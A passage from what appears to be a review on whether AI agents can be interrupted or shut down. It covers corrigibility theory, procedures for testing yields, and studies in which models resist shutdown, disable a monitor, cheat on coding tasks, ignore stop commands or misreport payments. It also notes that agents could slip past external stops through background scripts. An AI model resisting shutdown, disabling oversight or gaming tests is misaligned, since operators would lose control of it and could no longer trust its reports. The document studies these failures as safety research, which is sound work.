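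Cursor's experience is stronger evidence that the mechanism can work in language models, because Composer learned to exploit how its developers treated incomplete attempts. But those attempts ended in broken tool calls, not in a user taking the mouse. A direct test would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same interruptions, counting interrupted runs as failures for one copy and finishing them in a simulated desktop for the other. If the first copy then chose background scripts more often, or worked faster when a user was about to step in, the likely cause would be how interruptions were scored.

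## Whether an agent has reason to let itself be stopped

An agent that can plan ahead may resist a stop, even if no interruption ever affected its training, because it can work out that a stop would keep it from finishing its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," a short version of the argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

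### Why almost any goal favours avoiding a stop

Suppose an agent's only goal is to submit an expense form by noon, and at 11:50 the user is about to shut it down. The agent has a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it can't submit the form unless it keeps running. The same applies to nearly any goal that takes time. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues conclude in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent maximising almost any measure of success has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

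Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent whose goal is human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but may still gain by making them less likely to override it. It could do this without touching the off switch, for instance by reassuring the people in charge of it.

Critics accept that an agent can have an incentive to keep itself running but doubt that this incentive is strong or general. Clark cites the philosopher Gallow, who found that an agent with randomly chosen desires is no more likely than not to promote its own survival. Clark replies that an agent must keep running to achieve a goal that takes time, whatever random desires would favour, but concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, not its size. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar doubt about theorems showing that most possible goals favour keeping options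 open, because these theorems are of little help in predicting how one particular agent will behave.

David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people ask of it. A request to stop also gives the agent information. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent about to submit the form may no longer favour submitting it once the user objects.

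### Conditions for a corrigible agent

Soares and colleagues set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

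The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. An obvious approach is to give the agent a fixed reward, $c$, for shutting down when asked. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing the task, and the user presses the button 30% of the time. The agent can also block the button or trick the user into pressing it, but either action reduces its reward by 1.

| Agent's choice | Expected value |
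|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $7 + 0.3c$ |
| Block the button | $9$ |
| Trick the user into pressing it | $c - 1$ |

The agent blocks the button if $c$ is below about 6.7 and tricks the user if $c$ is above about 11.4. If the penalty for tampering is only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.1. Even a well-chosen reward stops working if the task's value rises or falls a lot before the task is finished.

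Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception would just lead the agent to look for ways to influence people without meeting the designers' definition of deception.

### Utility indifference and its defects

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it misbehaves. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator, so Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator is triggered.

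In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the reward for shutting down adjusts so that it always equals what the agent would expect from carrying on. If $U_N$ is the value of the normal task and $U_S$ the value of shutting down properly, an agent that has taken action $a$ receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

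In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not the user presses it. Blocking the button or tricking the user is worth 9, so the agent does neither.

The defect is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it places no value on keeping the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If leaving out the stop command saves any effort, the agent leaves it out, however dangerous the machinery would be in a shutdown. This violates the fourth condition. A desktop agent built this way would have no reason to make its background scripts check for the user.

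The agent may also press its own button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the plan is worth 10 under the formula. Soares and colleagues think calculating the expectation differently might fix this, but they consider the first defect harder to repair.

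### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an agent that tries to do what a person values but isn't sure what that is. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, but the agent doesn't.

| Agent's choice | Expected value |
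|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ |
| Switch off | $0$ |
| Defer to a faultless human | $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse for the agent than its other choices, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could do either good or harm. This is because a rational person stops the action exactly when it would do harm.

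People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

This is more than 2 only when $e$ is below 0.4, so the agent does better to act without asking when $e$ is above 0.4. At $e = 0.5$, the person's decision is no more informative than a coin flip.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A less extreme case is a distracted driver who looks up from a film and grabs the wheel. If such a driver is wrong more than 40% of the time, a car using this calculation would keep control. UN Regulation No. 157 similarly lets a car suppress a driver's steering when it is about to cause a collision.

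The car can wrongly decide not to defer because it relies on its own estimate of the driver's error rate. If the true rate is 10% and the car estimates 50%, it acts alone for an expected value of 2, when deferring would have been worth 5.

### Accidental touches and careless approvals

The original analysis assumed a bell curve for the agent's beliefs and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief and any pattern of error. It models a person who makes a mistake as a rational player with the opposite goal. The agent's choice then depends only on the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case.

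In the example, let $a$ be the probability that the person stops a good action and $b$ the probability that they allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

$$6 - 6a - 4b.$$

A user who often brushes the mouse by accident has a high $a$. If the same user never lets a bad action through, the agent should still defer as long as $a$ is below two-thirds. A user who approves everything without reading it has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so deferring is worth 2, the same as not asking.

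### When the agent is sure of its goal

The incentive to defer shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that the action is good. If the action is good with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least one half, deferring is worth $10(p - e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$. The agent therefore defers only if $e < 1 - p$.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Error rate below which it defers | Gain from deferring to a faultless human |
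|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100% | none | 0 |

An agent that is certain about what people want gains nothing from deferring, even to a person who never makes mistakes, and will bypass anyone who might make one. This is most dangerous when the agent is wrong, because that is when people most need the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, rather than make it as uncertain as possible, because an agent with no idea what people want is useless.

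Uncertainty about the details of its goal isn't enough to make an agent accept being stopped, either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent instructed to maximise people's satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them. Hudson objects that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to serve the person's interests, and nobody has a reliable way to build one.

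### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every case. The proof covers a class of problems in which the agent can tamper with its reward and the reward wrongly rates some catastrophes as good. Nayebi's agent instead has five separate objectives, in strict order of priority:

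1. Wait for the human's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule. For example, if the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval then lowers the agent's score by 86 points, and the agent could gain at most 85 from truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined.

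For a single decision, Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for approval, however often the human errs. This removes the 40% threshold and the protection it gave against bad human decisions. In the earlier example, deferring to a human who is wrong 90% of the time is worth −3. To guarantee that the human benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that the human stops every action that looks worse than shutting down, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average.

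The main practical objection is that constant requests for approval undermine this vigilance, as Seip and colleagues warned about security prompts.

Nayebi extends the proof to longer tasks and to objectives learned imperfectly, but only under restrictive conditions. Let $S$ be the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task reward, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor per step. Each safety margin must exceed $2S\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The smallest margin can't exceed the fourth weight, which is less than $S/4$, so $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$. The agent must value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one, which rules out most planning.

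Nayebi responds to doubts about implementation by arguing that only ordinary machine-learning problems remain, such as estimating each objective accurately. Under the stated conditions, the proof for long tasks also needs strengthening.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's transformation, which the previous section mentioned only as a redesigned reward, converts an existing goal into one that accepts stops and other changes. It has three parts:

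1. The software lets the agent refuse any stop at no cost, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the button.
2. The agent's reward for an action is what it predicts it would earn if it took that action and refused all stops.
3. The agent gets a small bonus, $\delta$, for accepting stops.

The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before the action has any effect, and doesn't count later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its future. The table shows the method applied to the earlier off-switch gridworld, with the same numbers.

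| Agent's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse stops | 42 | 42 |
| Go straight, accept stops | −29 | 42 + $\delta$ |
| Press the button first, refuse stops | 38 | 38 |
| Press the button first, accept stops | 38 | 38 + $\delta$ |

Hudson proves that the transformed agent accepts stops, even partway through an action, and performs as well as the original until someone asks it to stop. The proof covers any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. It assumes that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal is, and that blocking the stop channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

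Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they meant to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, but this fell to 1.0% with the transformed goal. They still cheated in 92.2% of cases, so an agent that accepts being stopped can do the wrong thing until someone stops it.

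Most worryingly, the design gives the agent a working way to refuse shutdown. If training instils the original goal but not the bonus, the agent also has a reason to refuse. Hudson replies that training always rewards accepting a stop more than refusing it, so it should favour acceptance even in a model that doesn't pursue its goal exactly.

The agent also plans as if it will refuse every stop, so it has no reason to save its work before a stop it expects. This is a drawback for a desktop agent whose user takes over at nine every morning.

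### Thornley's agents and the length of a run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good one-hour run to a bad one-hour run, but has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. It picks between those at random, however much either run is improved.

Earlier theorems suggesting that agents will nearly always care about when they shut down assume that an agent's preferences have no such gaps. Thornley points out that people's preferences often have them. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint.

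Most real choices affect only the probability of each length. With some further conditions, Thornley proves that the agent then compares options by

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected value of option $X$ if the run lasts for length $l$. The probability of each length drops out. Suppose the user may stop an agent after one hour, and the agent can pay 1 to make that much less likely.

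| | Value if stopped after 1 hour | Value if it runs for 2 hours | Chance of a stop after 1 hour | Ordinary expected value | Thornley's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Interfere with it | 9 | 19 | 1% | 18.9 | 28 |

Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, whereas an ordinary agent interferes with it. Unlike Hudson's agent, Thornley's still has a reason to save its work within the first hour, because the value of a short run counts in the sum.

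Thorstad's main objection is that such agents give up the benefits of running longer. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) describes a gridworld in which an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button to delay shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent always gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100.

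Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and measure usefulness only relative to the length the agent has chosen. Thornley replies that agents that follow the sum can still be useful, because they do good work at every length. But a desktop agent might fail to do even something harmless, such as keeping its cloud session alive, if its training treated the end of the session as a shutdown.

Hudson objects instead that the sum gives full weight to very unlikely run lengths. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run after a stop command, it may act as if that were certain and prepare for a long run when it should be shutting down.

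Philosophers have also argued that someone could lead an agent with gaps in its preferences through a series of trades until it pays for something it could have had for free, so the agent might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

The evidence that training can produce such agents is still limited. Cullen and colleagues' agents scored 0.75 to 0.77 out of 1 for neutrality in gridworlds not used in training. A language model scored 0.96, but only on multiple-choice questions about gridworlds.

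### From shutdown to a shared mouse

Most of this theory is about shutting an agent down or changing its goal, which may prevent the agent from ever finishing its task. A user who takes over the mouse usually only delays the task.

The difference changes the result of the off-switch game. Suppose that stopping a good action by mistake costs 0.1 in lost time, not the full 10, because the agent can resume afterwards. Deferring is now worth

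$$6 - 0.06a - 4b.$$

If the user stopped every bad action and also interrupted every good one by accident, deferring would still be worth 5.94, but it would be worth nothing if the stop were permanent.

| Event | What the agent loses | Incentive to resist |
|---|---|---|
| The user takes the mouse | Usually seconds or minutes | Very weak if it expects to resume |
| The user shuts the agent down | The rest of the task | Stronger if it cares only about the task |
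| A developer changes its goal | Future work towards the old goal | Potentially strongest, since the agent may then work against the old goal |

If users nearly always cancel the task after taking the mouse, an agent that plans ahead could treat any movement of the mouse as the start of a shutdown.

Several conclusions from the theory still apply to a shared desktop. The agent's estimate of the user's competence shouldn't decide whether a stop works, since even a well-meaning agent will overrule someone it considers unreliable. When a pause does little harm and can be reversed, the software can yield first and check afterwards whether the user meant it. A narrow exception is easier to justify for a car at speed, because a collision can't be undone.

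Soares and colleagues' fourth condition also matters for computer-use agents. A stop has to reach every script and sub-agent the agent has started, or they will keep running after the pointer stops moving.

Designers also have to decide what stopping means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent partway through constructing a building should halt its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the structure down. An automated car needs a minimum risk manoeuvre for the same reason. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that a ranked design by Benavoli and colleagues works only if the surrounding systems can cope with the move to a safe state.

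The proofs themselves apply less well to language models, because they describe agents that maximise a known reward or follow exact rules of choice, and language models may do neither. Biyani and colleagues found that present agents comply with most stop requests, though this doesn't establish why.

A model's motives matter less when something outside the model enforces the stop. A robot's protective stop works whatever movement its policy proposes next, and a desktop application can discard the model's clicks as soon as the user touches the mouse. *The Law of Stop* argues that because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulation should rely on permissions, gates and external layers that don't need the agent's cooperation.

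An external stop still depends on the agent's motives if the agent can tamper with it or work around it. The monitor in Hudson's experiment was separate from the models, but they usually disabled it when they had the option. A desktop agent could also move its work to a script or another machine that the stop doesn't cover. Developers can make tampering and workarounds harder by running the stop under an account the agent can't change, and by having it revoke the agent's logins as well as block its clicks.

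The agent can also influence whether anyone uses the stop. If it wrongly reports that a payment went to the right supplier, the user has no reason to intervene, and even a reliable stop button doesn't help. The user therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent didn't write.

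## Testing whether a system yields

A tester also needs a record that the agent didn't write, because an agent can report that it has stopped and still carry out a click it had queued. The procedure below is for a desktop agent. With different signals and measures, it also works for a robot cell or a car.

### A procedure for a desktop agent

The tester needs tasks with a known correct result, such as ordering a book to a given address, and a computer that can return to the same starting state after each run. The agent first tries each task without interruption. If it can't do the task, the tester can learn little from a failure after an interruption.

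The tester then interrupts at four points, each of which can expose a different fault:

| Interruption point | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| While the model is thinking | The agent later clicks on the basis of an old screenshot |
| While it is typing | The rest of the text goes into the person's window |
| During a drag | The mouse button stays down |
| Just before submission | The order goes through anyway |

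Random interruptions would mostly fall during model calls, which take up most of an agent's time. If dragging takes up 1% of a run, only about three of 300 random interruptions would fall during a drag. The test software should therefore track the agent's actions and interrupt shortly after the chosen action begins.

At each point, the tester tries a mouse movement, a key press, a spoken "stop" and a written one. The right response depends on the product, so the tester should write it down beforehand. A mouse movement should pause an agent that shares the pointer, but an agent in a background window should usually carry on. To measure false yields, in which the agent yields when it should carry on, the tester can brush the trackpad, type in an unrelated app, or include a web page that contains the words "stop now".

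Input simulated in software can invalidate the test, because an agent that ignores events flagged as coming from a program would also ignore the tester's events. A small USB device that imitates a mouse avoids this problem.

Software that the agent can't alter should log every input from the person and every action by the agent, using one clock. Suppose the agent is typing an address at 20 characters a second, and the person moves the mouse at 3.82 s. Two more characters arrive, at 3.85 s and 3.90 s, and then the agent stops. The person changes the house number from 12 to 21 and tells the agent to continue.

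| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yield time | From the person's first input to the machine's last action before it resumes | 0.08 s |
| Actions after the signal | Everything the agent carries out in that time | 2 keystrokes |
| Missed yield | The agent should have yielded but acted after a limit set in advance, such as 0.5 s | No |
| False yield | The agent yielded when nobody needed control | Needs separate runs |
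| Correct state after resumption | The result matches the person's latest wishes, keeps their edits and repeats nothing | Yes, if one order goes to number 21 |

After the person steps in, the tester has to keep watching for longer than the slowest model call takes, because an agent waiting for a call to finish looks as if it has stopped but may click six seconds later. The tester also needs a separate count of actions that can't be undone, because pressing Return once can do more harm than typing 20 letters.

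To score the final state, the tester should check the page as well as the agent's reply. Zou and colleagues describe a map task in which the user says partway through that the trip starts somewhere else. In the failed run, the old starting point stays in the form, so the agent reports travel times for the wrong route.

The tester also needs a fair comparison. In that study, the agent never received the added requirement in the uninterrupted runs, so the results can't be used to measure how much the interruption itself hurt performance. A better comparison would use uninterrupted runs in which the agent gets the complete request at the start.

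### Changes for a robot cell and a car

| | Robot cell | Car |
|---|---|---|
| The person's signal | Entering from each side, reaching over a scanner's beam, pushing the arm | Steering, braking, pressing the off switch |
| Difficult moments | Full speed, heaviest load, arm fully extended | A bend, a lane change, a vehicle alongside |
| Time | From entry to standstill | From the driver's input to the end of automated control |
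| Margin | The gap left when the arm stops | Time to collision, position in the lane |
| Missed yield | The gap is smaller than the safe distance | The car keeps steering against the driver |
| False yield | The arm stops for a passing trolley | A knee switches the automation off |
| Resumption | No restart while anyone is inside | No return to automation that the driver doesn't expect |

In a robot cell, the tester uses a dummy or test object instead of a person. A car also needs handover tests, where the driver's response is part of the result.

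Those tests need an exact end point. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies and found that researchers stopped timing at steering angles from 0.25° to 10°. A driver who turns the wheel at 20° per second reaches 0.25° after about 0.01 s and 10° after 0.5 s, so a study using the 10° threshold would record the same takeover as about half a second slower.

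Tests also need a measure of how well a person drives after taking over. The most common safety margin in the review was time to collision, the time left before the car would hit an obstacle if both kept their current speed. Researchers also measured how far the car strayed from the middle of its lane and how hard the driver braked.

### How many trials are enough

An agent that yields in all 300 trials may still miss some yields in use. If its true rate of missed yields is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

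$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a missed yield | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single missed yield in 300 trials raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

Four interruption points and four signals make 16 combinations. With 20 trials of each, the tester has 320 trials and can bound the average failure rate at just under 1%, but any one combination could fail up to 14% of the time. More trials make sense where a missed yield would do the most harm, such as just before a payment.

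Repeating the same task also adds less information than the number of trials suggests. If the tester runs $m$ trials on each task and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ trials are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 tasks, ten trials each and $\rho = 0.2$, 300 trials are worth about 107, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.8%.

Testing alone can't establish the reliability that robot standards require. To show with 95% confidence that a protective stop fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a tester would have to run it for three million hours, or about 340 years, without such a failure. Engineers must therefore calculate most of that reliability from the design and its components.

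For false yields, a rate that sounds low can be a nuisance over a working day. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each minute, the chance of at least one needless pause in an hour is

$$1 - 0.99^{60} = 45\%.$$

At a false-alarm rate of about 1% per minute, the chance of at least one false alarm over eight hours is 99%. To keep the hourly chance at 5%, the rate has to be below about 0.085% per minute. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58 hours of work without a false alarm.

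### Why percentiles matter more than averages

Suppose agent A yields within 0.1 s in 95 trials out of 100 and takes 4 s in the other five. Agent B always takes 0.4 s. Agent A has the better average, at about 0.3 s, but one user in 20 has to wait 4 s, long enough for the agent to finish a message and send it. The 99th percentile, 4 s for agent A and 0.4 s for agent B, shows that agent B is safer.

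The slowest of 300 trials gives an upper bound on the 99th percentile of yield times. The chance that all 300 are faster than the true 99th percentile is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If the slowest trial took 0.6 s, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that at least 99% of yields take no longer than 0.6 s.

These figures have to include missed yields, for instance by counting each one as longer than any measured time. Otherwise an agent that never stops in its worst cases would look faster than one that stops late. Average takeover times for drivers have the same problem, because they leave out drivers who never respond.

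### Interrupting a model while it reasons

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted language models partway through maths and programming problems. They first recorded how long each model reasoned about a problem, then interrupted it after 10% to 90% of that length. They ended the reasoning, asked for a faster answer or changed the problem.

- When the researchers ended the reasoning, models that had reasoned for longer generally gave better answers. But after an early stop, some continued to reason in the answer itself, making it up to ten times as long.
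- When asked to hurry, models sometimes gave up reasoning immediately and answered wrongly. This accounted for more than 90% of the new errors.
- When the problem changed late in the reasoning, performance fell by up to 60%. About 80% of the errors came from models that failed to accept and use the new information. A short note in the prompt solved this on the easier maths problems but only partly on the harder ones.

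A command to stop reasoning may not stop the model from producing text, so yield time should be measured until the output ends. The main tests used fairly small open-weight models because the interfaces to closed models provide no way to interrupt their reasoning.

Agents that act on web pages also struggle when users change their requests. In tests by Zou and colleagues, agents almost always failed if they never received the user's correction of a mistake in the request. They did much better if the message they missed only dropped a requirement.

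### Whether agents obey a request to stop

The best-known shutdown test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks. Thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

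How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. When the user's prompt told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each wording. The model complied immediately in 7% of runs without a warning and 84% with one. It complied in all 1,000 when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so the 93% of runs that failed without a warning weren't necessarily sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the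 two sets of rates aren't comparable.

In a one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, OpenAI's o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in 15% of 100 runs, with a 95% interval of 8% to 22%. Palisade had reported 23.4% for 1,000 runs. With the clearer wording, the replication found no bypasses in another 100 runs and concluded that the wording fully eliminated them. But 100 runs are too few to establish that, since by the formula above the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

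Biyani and colleagues ran the largest recent test, which produced the overall rates of 0.8% to 3.6% given earlier. They took 50 recorded runs or sessions from each of three sets of software tasks and inserted a stop request at ten points in each recording, in each of six wordings. They tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

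In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. Obeying one of these planted requests would be a false yield. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Missed stops, with check | Missed stops, no check | False stops on planted requests, no check |
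|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request but also most of the planted ones, while Qwen had the opposite problem. Setting the force threshold on a steering wheel involves the same trade-off, and better evidence helps in both cases. When Fable 5 could verify requests, its missed stops fell from 23.0% to essentially zero. The researchers didn't repeat the planted requests with the check available, so its effect on false stops is unknown.

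In most missed stops on the two benchmarks, the agent issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay. A test that looks only for refusals would therefore overlook most of these failures.

The reason given for the stop also mattered. Without the check, agents most often ignored warnings that they had nearly used up their token budget, the amount of text they may process. On Terminal-Bench 2, they missed 31.1% of these stops, compared with 3.1% when the reason given was a human overseer's order. Some agents took the budget warning as a reason to work faster instead of stopping immediately as instructed.

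On the third set, recorded conversations with software developers, four models each missed no stops in 3,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on each model's miss rate would be 0.1%. But the trials came from only 50 conversations, and if all the trials from each conversation had the same outcome, the bound would be nearly 6%.

The test software also blocked the agents' commands, so the results show only what an agent would try to do after a request, not whether a running process would end. The test would also give a perfect score to an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request.

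A stop needs testing in realistic conditions, as one incident shows. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had tried an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks before using it on a real one. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent then deleted emails without asking for confirmation, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) adds that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue said it had lost the instruction to ask first when its software condensed the earlier conversation to save space. Tests should therefore include tasks long enough to trigger this condensing, and should check written stop commands separately from ending the process.

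### A motive to continue or confusion about instructions

Researchers disagree about why models fail to stop. Google DeepMind attributes the maths-test results mainly to confusion about which instruction took priority. Clear wording removed the resistance, even when the model was told that a newer one would replace it. Gemini also complied in all 1,000 runs when the shutdown came after it had finished the task. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

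A critic commenting on that post argued that clear wording doesn't rule out a motive to continue, because a model may work out that staying on would help it finish its task but give more weight to an explicit order. A member of the team replied that this reasoning depends on the task in the prompt, and so isn't evidence of a general drive to survive.

The later results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons agents gave. On Terminal-Bench 2, agents expressed doubt that the request was genuine in 38.6% of the missed stops and said the task came first in 22.0%. In the developer conversations, the agent had already verified the request in 60.8% of the missed stops, so doubt about its source can't explain those. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko found in *Instrumental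 Choices* (2026) that agents do sometimes work around restrictions to finish a task.

A tendency to finish the assigned task fits the evidence better than a wish to survive does. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to a user trying to stop a payment. Clearer instructions can fix confusion, but they may not be enough for an agent that puts its task first.

### What no public benchmark covers

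Public tests of interruption mostly use messages that arrive between an agent's actions. No public benchmark appears to test what happens when a person grabs the mouse while a desktop agent is typing or dragging. None appears to check whether the agent releases held keys, how often an accidental touch stops it, or whether it preserves the person's edits when it resumes.

Some newer benchmarks cover related problems. *IHBench* (2026) tests how well voice agents recover when a user interrupts a fixed sequence of steps, in fields such as healthcare and travel. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) interrupts a navigating agent with a new task, then tests whether it can return to the original one. According to the paper, no earlier navigation benchmark is known to test this systematically.

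Feng and colleagues want policymakers and independent evaluators to develop tests of whether interface features such as interruption and takeover work as expected. The evaluators would need limits to test against. UN Regulation No. 157 gives car testers limits such as four seconds to escalate a warning, but rules for AI systems are seldom that specific. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that brings them to a safe state. *The Law of Stop* examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explained when a stopped system may resume.
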